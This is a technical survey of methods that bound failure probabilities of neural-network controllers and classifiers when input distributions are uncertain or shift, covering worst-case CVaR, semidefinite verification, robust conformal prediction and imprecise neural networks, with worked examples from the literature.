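The distributions in this set can have any shape. Besides the normal distribution, they include lopsided ones, ones concentrated on a few points, and heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

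### The price of an unknown shape

Suppose a car's sideways error has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an error of 3 or more is a violation. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a violation is 0.00135. Over the credal set of all distributions with this mean and standard deviation, the probability of exceeding the mean by at least k standard deviations can be as high as 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.10 for k = 3. A distribution with probability 0.1 on an error of 3 and 0.9 on an error of −1/3 reaches this limit.

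The quadratic q(x) = ((x + 1/3)/(10/3))² proves the bound. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever x is at least 3, so the probability of a violation cannot exceed the average of q. The average of a quadratic depends only on the mean and variance, so it equals (1 + 1/9)/(100/9) = 0.1 for every distribution in K. The methods below search for quadratics of this kind in many dimensions.

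When only the mean and covariance are known, the required margin grows steeply as the allowed violation rate falls. To guarantee at most one violation in a thousand, the limit must lie 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.1 under a normal distribution.

### Average loss in the worst cases

A violation probability does not say how bad the violations are. Two controllers may both leave the lane in 5% of cases, one by ten centimetres and the other by two metres. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst fraction ε of cases. For a loss L, it is

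CVaR_ε(L) = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/ε }.

The best t is the loss that separates the worst ε of cases from the rest, and the second term adds the average excess above it in those cases. Worst-case CVaR is the largest CVaR over all distributions in the credal set K. If L is positive exactly when the system violates its specification, a worst-case CVaR of at most zero implies that the violation probability is at most ε for every distribution in K. The same condition also limits how severe violations can be, because safe margins must offset large violations within the worst ε of cases.

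For a loss that is linear in the inputs, Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement*, give the worst case as the mean plus √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations. At ε = 0.05 this is 4.36 standard deviations. Their formulas also show how much extra knowledge about the shape would help:

| Known besides mean and variance | Largest probability of exceeding the mean by 3 standard deviations | Largest CVaR at ε = 0.05, in standard deviations above the mean |
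|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 4.36 |
| Symmetric | 0.056 | 3.16 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.025 | 2.98 |
| Normal | 0.00135 | 2.06 |

When only the mean and covariance are known, the worst-case CVaR is roughly twice its value under a normal distribution, but the worst-case exceedance probability is 74 times its normal value. If the distribution is also known to be symmetric with a single peak, the worst-case probability is still 18 times the normal value.

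### Replacing ReLU with quadratic inequalities

A network's output is not a quadratic function of its input, so these results do not apply to it directly. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, bridge the gap by replacing each activation function with quadratic inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. For y = ReLU(x), these are

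y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy.

The equation requires y to be either 0 or x, and the inequalities require it to be the larger of the two. Any two neurons also satisfy a further inequality, because the slope of ReLU between two points always lies between 0 and 1.

The verifier then looks for a weighted sum of these constraints that proves the requirement. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y ≤ 1. The following identity holds for all numbers x and y:

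(1 − x²) + 2(xy − y²) + 2(y − 1) = −(x − y)² − (y − 1)².

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, the first term is at least zero for every permitted input, and the second is zero because y = ReLU(x). The last term therefore cannot be positive, which proves the claim.

For a real network, the weights come from solving a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem over matrices in which certain quadratic expressions must never change sign. Standard solvers can handle it without getting stuck in a local optimum. If the solver finds suitable weights, the network meets the requirement, but the network may still be safe if it finds none, because the quadratic constraints can allow outputs that the network never produces.

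Fazlyab and colleagues tested how tight the bounds were on random networks with ten inputs. For one hidden layer, the average upper bound on the output was 1.12, compared with a true maximum of 1.07. For two layers, it was 2.52, compared with 2.04. The two-layer bound took 8 seconds to compute, while an exact method took 26. The exact method had no results for deeper networks. At five layers, the semidefinite bound was 219 and took 165 seconds, while a much faster linear relaxation gave 3,005.

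The largest networks that Fazlyab and colleagues tested had four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Linking every pair of those 400 neurons would take 79,800 weights. The researchers acknowledge that semidefinite programmes scale poorly, although most of the links in their experiments turned out to be redundant.

### From bounded inputs to a mean and covariance

In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019), the same three researchers extended the method to random inputs. They first construct an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p:

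(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/(1 − p),

where n is the number of inputs. This holds for every distribution in K(μ, Σ). A semidefinite programme then finds a small ellipsoid that encloses all the resulting outputs. If the safe region contains this output ellipsoid, the violation probability is at most 1 − p.

With two inputs and p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 40, compared with 6.0 for a normal distribution, so the region is about 2.6 times as wide in every direction. The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons and normally distributed inputs, so they did not test the wider region on the other distributions it is meant to cover.

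Kishida (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR*, replaces the probability with worst-case CVaR. The sufficient condition uses three symmetric matrices: P describes the inputs, Q the activation functions, and S the requirement on the network f. Suppose that

- worst-case CVaR_ε of −[x, 1]ᵀ P [x, 1] ≤ 0 over K(μ, Σ),
- [z, φ(z), 1]ᵀ Q [z, φ(z), 1] ≥ 0 for every input z to the activation functions φ, and
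- M_in(P) + M_mid(Q) + M_out(S) ⪯ 0.

Then

worst-case CVaR_ε of [x, f(x), 1]ᵀ S [x, f(x), 1] ≤ 0 over K(μ, Σ).

The three M terms express the matrices in the same variables, the input and all the hidden neurons, so that they can be added. The symbol ⪯ 0 means the resulting quadratic expression is never positive. In the small example above, the M terms correspond to the three terms on the left of the identity.

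That example also shows why the condition works. Rearranging the identity gives 2(y − 1) ≤ x² − 1 for every x, including values outside the range from −1 to 1, so the CVaR of 2(y − 1) is at most that of x² − 1. For an input with mean 0 and variance 0.05, the worst-case CVaR of x² at ε = 0.05 is 0.05/0.05 = 1, so that of x² − 1 is zero. The worst 5% of outputs therefore average at most 1 under every distribution in the credal set. This bound is close to the exact worst case, 0.975.

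Kishida notes that the matrix inequality is essentially the same as in the earlier work and takes the same amount of computation to check. Only the condition on the inputs is new, and a semidefinite programme can check that too. When inputs are bounded, a verifier can identify neurons that are always on or always off and tighten their constraints. These tighter constraints may fail for some distributions in a credal set defined only by a mean and covariance, because the set includes distributions with inputs arbitrarily far from the mean. The ellipsoid method avoids this problem because it analyses the network only inside a bounded region.

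### Experiments with heavy-tailed inputs

Kishida's closed-loop experiment used a controller with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output, and a physical system with linear dynamics. The state had mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each direction. At ε = 0.1, the input region is a disc of radius 2.24. If the state were normally distributed, a disc of radius 1.07 would contain 90% of states. The semidefinite programme computed an ellipse for the next state from the larger disc.

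The ellipse was identical to the one from the 2019 probabilistic method. Kishida proves that the two input regions coincide when the input region is an ellipsoid of fixed shape and ε = 1 − p. Some samples from Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails, fell outside the ellipses, but the guarantee allows a fraction of up to ε outside.

The experiment covers one step of the closed loop, and the result cannot simply be repeated for later steps. Because the controller is non-linear, the covariance of the next state depends on the full distribution of the current one. Bounded sets are easier to extend to later steps. For a controller with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, Fazlyab and colleagues proved that if both state variables start within 0.65 of zero, they stay there at every later step. The proof covered only a small part of the permitted range, which was 5.

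Kishida's method improves on the ellipsoid method because it accepts shapes such as half-spaces and polytopes. Ellipsoids become very large with many inputs. With 64 inputs and ε = 0.2, the ellipsoid extends 17.9 standard deviations in every direction, while a bound on a single linear combination of the inputs needs only 2.

The classification experiment has 64 inputs, the pixels of small images of handwritten digits. The network has 32 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and classifies 98% of test images correctly. Kishida drew artificial inputs from six families of distributions, all with the mean and covariance of the images of "6", and measured the margin by which the score for "6" exceeded the highest other score:

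| Distribution | Classified as 6 | Average margin | Average margin in the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100% | 8.11 | 6.45 |
| Normal | 100% | 7.12 | 4.28 |
| Power law | 97.3% | 7.64 | 3.94 |
| Lognormal | 98.6% | 7.42 | 3.87 |
| Weibull | 98.5% | 7.32 | 3.83 |
| Student's t | 94.3% | 5.84 | −0.09 |

The error rate under the t-distribution is 5.7%, well below the 20% that ε = 0.2 allows. But the errors are large enough to pull the average margin of the worst fifth below zero, which we could not tell from the error rate alone.

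Kishida concludes that the approach handles heavy tails effectively, but these numbers come from samples and are not a certificate. The paper describes a check of whether the mean and covariance satisfy the input condition but does not report the result. The negative margin does not establish whether the formal requirement is met either, because that requirement compares "6" with each other digit separately, while the table uses whichever digit scores highest on each image.

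### When the mean and covariance are estimates

All these guarantees assume that engineers know the mean and covariance exactly. In practice, engineers estimate both from data, and the estimates almost never equal the true values. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a credal set built on the estimates therefore misses the true distribution with probability one. Kishida recommends choosing ε with the size of the dataset in mind and checking the CVaR on held-out data, but gives no formula for adjusting ε.

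Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, calculate what the estimation costs. Given N independent samples of n inputs, they draw an ellipsoid of size λ² around the estimated mean, shaped by the estimated covariance. The probability that the next input falls outside is at most about

n/λ² + n/N.

The first term is the bound for exactly known values. The second comes from the limited data, and enlarging the ellipsoid cannot remove it. With five inputs, a bound of one in a thousand therefore requires more than 5,000 samples. The digit dataset has 1,797 images, or roughly 180 of each digit, so with 64 inputs the bound cannot fall below about 0.35, which is above Kishida's ε of 0.2. The bound is also an average over possible datasets, so an unlucky dataset can give a worse result.

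The usual remedy is to enlarge the credal set to include every distribution whose mean and covariance are close to the estimates. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) describes how Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye use the data to compute confidence regions for the mean and covariance, which gives a bound that holds at a chosen confidence level. *A dynamic game approach to distributionally robust safety specifications for stochastic systems* (2017) uses a similar set for the disturbances acting on a control system, and looks for the control rule with the highest worst-case probability of safety.

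Nguyen and colleagues propose a ball of radius ρ around the estimates. For a single input, the distance is the square root of the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. The worst-case CVaR then becomes

estimated mean + α × estimated standard deviation + ρ√(1 + α²), with α = √((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.05 and an estimated standard deviation of 1, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.1 raises the result from 4.36 to 4.81 above the estimated mean.

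A larger set of this kind would fit into Kishida's method without a new analysis of the network, because the matrix inequality does not involve the mean or covariance. Only the input condition needs checking again. An ellipsoid centred on the estimated mean μ can be made to satisfy it by widening the ellipsoid about 10% in each direction, provided the true average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ is at most 1.2 times the estimated covariance.

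Choosing the radius ρ is harder. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ρ can shrink in proportion to 1/√N if the true distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails fall off at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. But the constants in their formula depend on the unknown distribution, and the assumption rules out the heavy-tailed distributions that were a main reason for using the credal set. They warn that the ordinary sample mean and covariance are unsuitable for heavy tails. More robust estimators, such as the median of the means of several groups of data, achieve the same rate under weaker assumptions.

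More data can shrink the ball around the estimated mean and covariance, but the set still contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Even with unlimited data, the worst-case probability of exceeding the mean by three standard deviations remains 0.10. Kuhn and colleagues note that such sets always include implausible distributions that ample data could rule out, which is why researchers turned to sets of distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data.

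## How much can a tested failure rate grow when the distribution shifts?

A credal set defined by a distance contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the tested one. Testing gives a failure rate for the tested distribution, and the chosen distance limits how much higher that rate can be in use. For rare failures, this limit can depend more on how distance is measured than on the amount of testing.

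### Testing under one distribution

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability (the zero-failure bound) is about 3/n. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. One failure among the n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that calculates how many samples a claim needs and, if a network misses its requirement, how far to relax that requirement. One example is TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images so that a simple rule can steer the aircraft towards the centreline. The requirement was that after 100 metres of taxiing with noisy images, the aircraft should be within 1 metre of the centreline with probability at least 0.9. After 381 simulator runs,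 which took two hours, the toolbox found that this requirement was not met.

Relaxing the limit by 0.9 metres would have let 90% of the runs pass. But with 381 runs, the measured pass rate is accurate only to within 10 percentage points (at 99.9% confidence), so the true rate could be as low as 80%. A second method in the toolbox uses the worst sampled run as the new limit. It gave 1.25 metres, which does support the claim of a 90% pass rate. Both figures apply to one starting position and one kind of image noise.

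### Conformal prediction

Counting passes and failures ignores how close each run came to failing. Conformal prediction uses the size of past prediction errors to build an interval that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. It requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

Suppose a model predicts a car's stopping distance, and engineers want a bound that the model's error on the next stop will exceed with probability at most ε. They fit the model on one set of stops and keep n others for calibration. For each calibration stop, they compute a score, such as the absolute difference between the predicted and actual distances. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the bound, where the brackets mean rounding up. For ε = 0.05, this is the largest score if n = 19 and the 951st smallest if n = 1,000.

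This works because, if the next stop and the 19 old ones come from the same conditions, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the new score exceeds all the old ones with probability 1/20. The argument requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. If 19 stops on a dry road are followed by one in the rain, the scores are not exchangeable, because the last stop is much more likely than the others to have the largest score.

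The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 scores, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this average guarantee from one that holds for the calibration set at hand with a stated confidence. For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, engineers would need to use roughly the 962nd smallest score as the threshold instead of the 951st. Using the largest score gives the zero-failure bound again, since with 95% confidence the next score exceeds that threshold with probability at most about 3/n.

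Coverage is also an average over conditions. Suppose coverage is 100% on dry stops and 50% on wet stops. If 10% of stops are wet, average coverage is 95%. If the share of wet stops rises to 30%, average coverage falls to 85%, even though the car and the model are the same.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of effect on nine datasets by giving more weight to test cases at one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Intervals designed for 95% coverage often covered less than that, sometimes much less, even when the shift was small. It also cites an experiment in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Error rates on the new images were 50 to 100% higher, so even trying to reproduce a distribution can shift it enough to matter.

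### From the tested rate to the rate in use

Let P be the distribution in testing and Q the distribution in use, with failure probabilities p and q.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Failure is one such event, so if the distance is at most τ,

q ≤ p + τ.

In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025), Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent definition: the distance is the smallest possible share of pairs that differ when each run in testing is paired with a run in use. In the worst case, every run that changes becomes a failure. This covers contaminated distributions, in which a fraction τ of runs comes from an unknown source, so the bound on q cannot fall below τ however much engineers test.

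The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q relative to P is the average, over runs in use, of ln(Q/P), the logarithm of how many times more probable each run is in use than in testing. Grouping the runs into failures and passes cannot increase the divergence. If it is at most D, then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

The bound is the largest q that satisfies this. For p = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, it is about 0.0038, or 38 times the tested rate.

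A divergence of 0.01 is usually considered small. Two normal distributions with the same spread have this divergence if their means differ by 0.14 standard deviations. If failure means exceeding a fixed limit, this shift raises a failure rate of 0.0001 to only about 0.00017. The bound is much higher because it covers the worst distribution with that divergence, which makes every failing run 38 times more probable and leaves the probabilities of other runs almost unchanged. The bound also depends on the order of the two distributions. If the limit of 0.01 applies to the divergence of P relative to Q, the failure rate can reach about 0.0105.

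A bound on the likelihood ratio is a stronger assumption. If no run is more than M times as probable in use as in testing, then q ≤ Mp. The table shows how each of the three bounds changes as the tested rate falls. Their budgets are not equivalent, so values in the same row are not directly comparable.

| Tested rate | Total variation 0.01 | Kullback–Leibler 0.01 | Likelihood ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
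| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.084 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0082 | 0.002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0038 | 0.0002 |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.0016 | 0.000002 |

3,000 test runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001, so the bounds in the 0.001 row hold with the same confidence. Reducing the tested rate from 0.0001 to 0.000001 takes a hundred times as many runs, but it hardly changes the total variation bound and lowers the Kullback–Leibler bound by a little more than half. Only the likelihood-ratio bound falls in proportion to the tested rate.

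The bounded ratio provides that benefit only by assuming that no condition in use, however rare, was absent from testing. This assumption is hard to defend for a vehicle on public roads. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q relative to P has the same restriction, because it is infinite if Q includes conditions that have probability zero under P. Aolaritei and colleagues consider this a key limitation of such divergences. Total variation allows new conditions as long as their share of Q is at most τ.

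If engineers know the ratio itself and not just a bound on it, they can reweight the calibration data to match the conditions of use. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) notes that this requires a known or very accurately estimated ratio and an unchanged relationship between inputs and outcomes. Reweighting could correct for more rain, but not for worn brakes that change how the car responds to rain.

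### Small movements and near misses

A difference of one millimetre between every position in testing and its counterpart in use is physically tiny, but it can make the distances above large or even infinite if positions vary very little to begin with. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the movement into account, because it is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn P into Q.

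To bound the failure rate, pair each run in use with a test run so that the average distance between them is at most w. If a run in use fails, its partner either lies within a margin r of the failure region or is more than r away from the run in use. Since the average distance is w, at most a fraction w/r of the pairs can be more than r apart. Therefore

q ≤ P(within r of failure) + w/r.

The bound holds for every r, so engineers can choose the r that makes it lowest. Increasing r shrinks the second term but means that more harmless runs count as near misses.

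If a car fails when its sideways error reaches 1 metre, and that error in testing is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the tested failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. With w = 1 millimetre, the best margin is about 34 centimetres and the bound is about 0.0034. The bound is slightly loose, since the exact worst case is about 0.0026. So large an increase is possible because the average shift can be 1 millimetre even if a few runs in a thousand move by 40 centimetres, as long as the rest do not move. If instead no run moves by more than a millimetre, the term w/r disappears, and the failure rate cannot exceed the tested probability of coming within a millimetre of failure.

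Testers should therefore record near misses as well as failures. If none of 3,000 runs comes within 34 centimetres of the limit, the first term is at most 0.001 with 95% confidence, and the whole bound for w = 1 millimetre is about 0.004. The distance w and the margin must be in the same units. If w describes a shift in the network's inputs, engineers can multiply it by the network's maximum slope to bound the shift in its outputs, although a large network's slope may be too high for this bound to be useful.

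*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) applies this idea to whole trajectories. The method uses sampled runs to compute small sets, one for each time step, meant to contain the state. It then replaces each sampled trajectory with all trajectories within a distance R of it (its neighbours), and bounds the probability that a new trajectory has a neighbour outside the sets. If failure means leaving the sets, this is the near-miss probability used in the Wasserstein bound. The bound on this probability is lower when fewer sampled trajectories have a neighbour on or beyond the boundary. The optimisation can leave out a few extreme trajectories, which makes the sets smaller but weakens the guarantee. The paper also derives an explicit bound for distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance.

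### Robust conformal prediction

Robust conformal prediction maintains the target coverage under a limited shift by using a higher score as the bound. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of divergences, the worst-case quantile over all distributions within the permitted divergence equals a higher quantile of the tested distribution. The level of that quantile depends on ε and the permitted divergence, but not on the distribution of the scores. For ε = 0.05 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the level rises from 95% to about 97.5%.

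Their theorem formally excludes total variation, but a direct argument covers that distance. A shift of τ can lower the probability of staying below any fixed threshold by at most τ, so engineers who need coverage of 1 − ε after the shift can aim for 1 − ε + τ in testing. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for both the average guarantee and the guarantee for a particular calibration set.

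With a correction for the finite number of calibration points, the required level is

(1 + 1/n)(1 − ε + τ).

For ε = 0.05, τ = 0.03 and n = 1,000, this is 1.001 × 0.98, or about 98.1%. The bound is therefore the 981st smallest score instead of the 951st. If the errors are normally distributed, the interval becomes about 20% wider. If they are heavy-tailed, the increase can be much larger because the highest scores are far apart.

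The level cannot exceed 100%, so this example needs at least 49 calibration points, compared with 19 without a shift. With fewer, even the largest score is too low. If τ is at least ε, no amount of data gives a finite bound, because the shift could make errors arbitrarily large in 5% of cases. If τ is smaller than ε but the true shift exceeds τ, the guarantee weakens gradually. With a true shift of 0.05 instead of 0.03, coverage in the example is still at least 93%.

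*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) criticises Cauchois and colleagues' approach for not distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them. Treating the two separately, instead of using a single budget for every kind of shift, can give smaller prediction sets.

Aolaritei and colleagues combine two other kinds of shift. In their credal set, every case can move by up to a fixed distance, and a fraction of cases can also change arbitrarily. They show that such a shift in the data causes the same kind of shift in the scores, which are much easier to analyse because they are single numbers. If wear can add up to 20 centimetres to the error in stopping distance, and 3% of stops can change in any way, the robust bound is the 981st score plus 20 centimetres. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction to plan safe paths among other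 agents whose behaviour may differ from the training data.

### Reachable sets under a sim-to-real gap

A reachable set contains the states a system can reach at a given time, and a flowpipe is the sequence of these sets over a whole run. If a flowpipe avoids all unsafe states, every run inside it is safe. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) computes flowpipes for systems that engineers can simulate but cannot describe with equations, and allows for differences between the simulator and the real system.

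Hashemi and colleagues first train a ReLU network, called a surrogate, to predict a whole trajectory from its starting state. Predicting the trajectory all at once prevents errors from building up from step to step. A neural network verifier then encloses every trajectory that the surrogate can produce from the permitted starting states. Finally, they enlarge this enclosure to allow for the surrogate's errors.

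The method simulates new trajectories and scores each by its largest scaled error over all state variables and time steps. Using one score per trajectory keeps the scores independent, even though errors within a trajectory depend on each other. Robust conformal prediction turns these scores into an error bound that allows for a total variation distance of up to τ between the original and shifted distributions. Expanding the flowpipe by the corresponding amount in every direction gives a set that contains a whole trajectory of the shifted system with at least the chosen probability.

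Using one score per trajectory greatly reduces the number of calibration trajectories needed. An earlier method by the same group bounded each error separately and divided the permitted failure probability among them. A drone with 12 state variables has 1,200 errors over 100 time steps, so a 99.99% guarantee would have needed at least 24 million calibration trajectories. With a single score, about 10,000 are enough.

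The drone had a neural network controller that kept it hovering at a set height. To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, Hashemi and colleagues multiplied the variance of the simulated noise by 1.8 in one test and 2.2 in another. They also tested an unstable oscillator with increased noise. The table gives the measured coverage of the error bound alone and of the complete flowpipe, with ordinary and robust conformal prediction:

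| System | Permitted shift τ | Target | Error bound, ordinary | Error bound, robust | Flowpipe, ordinary | Flowpipe, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 1.8 times the variance | 0.15 | 80% | 70.9% | 88.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Drone, 2.2 times the variance | 0.25 | 70% | 49.6% | 80.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 55.7% | 95.9% | 56.5% | 95.9% |

The ordinary error bounds all missed their targets, and the robust ones all met them. For the drone, even the ordinary flowpipe contained every test trajectory, because the enclosure of the surrogate was loose enough to make up for the failed error bound. A tighter enclosure might not have been. The benefit of the robust method is clearer for the oscillator, where the ordinary flowpipe missed its target by about 20 percentage points.

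All the shifted systems were simulators with more noise. Hashemi and colleagues fixed τ in advance and used 300,000 trajectories to check that the actual shift was smaller, which would be hard to do with a physical drone. The targets of 70 to 80% are also far too low for a safety requirement. They computed flowpipes with a 99.99% guarantee only for τ = 0. Because the loss is additive, such a guarantee requires τ to be below 0.0001.

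The size of τ also depends on which distributions it compares. One simulator has 1.8 times the noise variance of the other in 12 variables at each of 100 steps, so a full record of one flight would almost always be enough to identify which simulator produced it. The total variation between the distributions of whole trajectories is therefore close to 1, and a bound based on it would be useless. Hashemi and colleagues estimated the total variation between the distributions of scores at 0.14. The guarantee depends only on this smaller number, but the number depends on the surrogate as well as the physical system, so engineers would have to assess it again whenever they retrain the surrogate.

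In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) make the flowpipes smaller. They train a separate small network for each segment of the trajectory, which lets the verifier compute the surrogate's reachable sets exactly in more cases. They also centre the error region on the average error and align it with the directions in which the errors vary most. The previous method used a box centred on zero with sides parallel to the state variables, which is larger than necessary when errors in different variables are correlated.

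The largest test was a simulated vehicle powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps. The target of 95% coverage with τ = 0.04 required calibrating the error bound at about 99% in simulation. The shifted system had 20% more noise variance. The paper plots its trajectories against the flowpipe but gives no measured coverage, so the test shows that the method can handle a system of this size but doesn't show how much safety margin remains after the shift.

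A set can also contain most of the probability without closely matching the shape of the true reachable set. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) examines when it does both. A flowpipe with 99% coverage may leave out a narrow region that one run in a hundred enters, so it cannot rule out the system reaching an obstacle there.

### Shifts caused by the controller

Changing the controller can shift the distribution even if the road, the weather and the vehicle stay the same. Suppose engineers use conformal prediction to bound the error of a dynamics model, then design a controller with a safety margin equal to that bound. The new controller takes the system to different states, where the model's errors may be larger. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the controller this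 way can make a safe system unsafe.

In their example, the state x must not fall below zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, where u is the command, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the model has the direction wrong. During calibration, a simple controller always gives the same negative command. This increases x, and every run is safe. The engineers measure the model error, compute its conformal bound r, and build a controller that must satisfy

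u + γx ≥ r,

where γ is a positive constant. According to the model, this keeps x from falling below zero even if the prediction is wrong by r. Near x = 0, the controller therefore gives a large positive command, which in reality pushes x below zero. With a calibration command of −1, runs of one time unit and 95% coverage, r is about 6.3. A larger margin would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

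The conformal bound was valid for the calibration controller, but the controller that used it produced a different distribution. Collecting new data and recalculating the bound changes the controller again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this circularity by updating the controller gradually. Before each update, they bound how much the new controller could increase the model error along any trajectory. They include this increase in the margin, run the new controller, and use the resulting data for the next update. The method requires a bound on how much trajectories can change when the controller changes, which engineers have to derive from assumptions about the partly unknown dynamics.

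*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with the same problem for groups of agents, where updating the safety margins changes how the agents behave, which in turn changes the scores used to set the margins. It compares the scores before and after an update under the same random events. If the update cannot raise the score by more than a known amount in any run, adding this amount to the old threshold preserves the coverage without using any of the permitted failure probability.

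## What do imprecise neural networks guarantee?

An imprecise neural network learns a range for each prediction, whereas conformal prediction adds a margin computed from a model's past errors. It is an ensemble of several networks trained for the same task, and their largest and smallest outputs serve as upper and lower estimates. In *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (2023, accepted at the control systems conference HSCC for 2025), Dutta, Caprio and colleagues use such an ensemble to predict how well a controlled system will perform from a given initial state. They present the resulting bound as valid for a whole family of distributions over initial states.

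### Predicting a range of scores

The method is meant for systems that engineers can simulate but whose state has too many dimensions for reachable sets. The simulator starts the closed loop in an initial state x and returns a score y for the run, such as the average reward or the smallest distance to an obstacle. Dutta and colleagues train k small networks f₁, …, f_k to predict y from x, and define

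upper(x) = max of f₁(x), …, f_k(x)
lower(x) = min of f₁(x), …, f_k(x).

If three networks predict 0.90, 0.94 and 0.97, the range is 0.90 to 0.97 and the disagreement is 0.07. These networks are separate from the controller, which does not change.

For a single known distribution, training minimises the loss

E[max(y − upper(x), 0)²] + E[max(lower(x) − y, 0)²] + β E[upper(x) − lower(x)].

The first two terms penalise scores outside the range. The third term penalises wide ranges, because otherwise the ensemble could reach zero loss by predicting a very wide range for every input. The tightness parameter β sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the β in a confidence level of 1 − β.

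If engineers only partly know the distribution, the loss takes the worst case over two credal sets: the possible distributions of the initial state, and the possible distributions of the score from each initial state. The second set matters when the dynamics are random.

### Searching for disagreement

Random samples cover very little of a space with dozens of dimensions, so Dutta and colleagues use active learning, in which the program selects where to collect more data. It first simulates 200 random initial states and trains the ensemble on the scores. Sherlock, a neural network verifier, then finds the initial state where the networks' predictions differ most. The program simulates 200 more states from a box around that point, retrains the ensemble and repeats. After 20 rounds, it has run 4,200 simulations.

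Sherlock finds the largest or smallest output of a ReLU network over a region of inputs. It encodes the network as a mixed integer linear programme, with whole-number variables that record which ReLUs are on, and speeds up the search by following the network's gradient. The disagreement among three networks is the largest of six differences, such as f₁ − f₂. Each difference is a ReLU network, so Sherlock can maximise them one at a time.

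Networks with different random starting weights tend to agree near their training data and differ elsewhere, and the search relies on this. Dutta and colleagues found that Gaussian processes, a common alternative that also estimates uncertainty, scale poorly beyond about ten dimensions.

Finally, Sherlock computes the smallest lower estimate over all explored regions, and the program subtracts a safety margin to get the guaranteed score. Sherlock can prove that it has found the minimum of the networks' lower estimate, but the simulator could still return a score below that minimum. If all three networks overestimate the score in a region by the same amount, their estimates match there, and neither the search nor the minimum reveals the error.

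### The theorem and its proof

The theorem holds for any λ > 0 and uses a margin of λβ:

P(lower(x) − λβ ≤ y ≤ upper(x) + λβ) ≥ 1 − 1/λ for every distribution in the credal set.

With β = 0.001 and λ = 20, the margin is 0.02 and the coverage is at least 95%.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single distribution. Suppose the ensemble minimises the loss exactly, and consider raising the upper estimate by a tiny amount t everywhere. The width term rises by βt. The first term falls by about 2t times the average excess, where the excess is max(y − upper(x), 0). The total cannot fall, because the loss was already at its minimum. Therefore

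E[max(y − upper(x), 0)] ≤ β/2.

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average m is at least a with probability at most m/a. The probability that y exceeds the upper estimate by more than λβ is therefore at most (β/2)/(λβ) = 1/(2λ). The same bound applies to y falling below the lower estimate by more than λβ, so the probability of either is at most 1/λ.

The parameter β cancels out, so it affects the size of the margin but not the coverage. A lower bound on performance needs only the half of the proof that deals with low scores, so for λ = 20 the proof actually gives 97.5% coverage.

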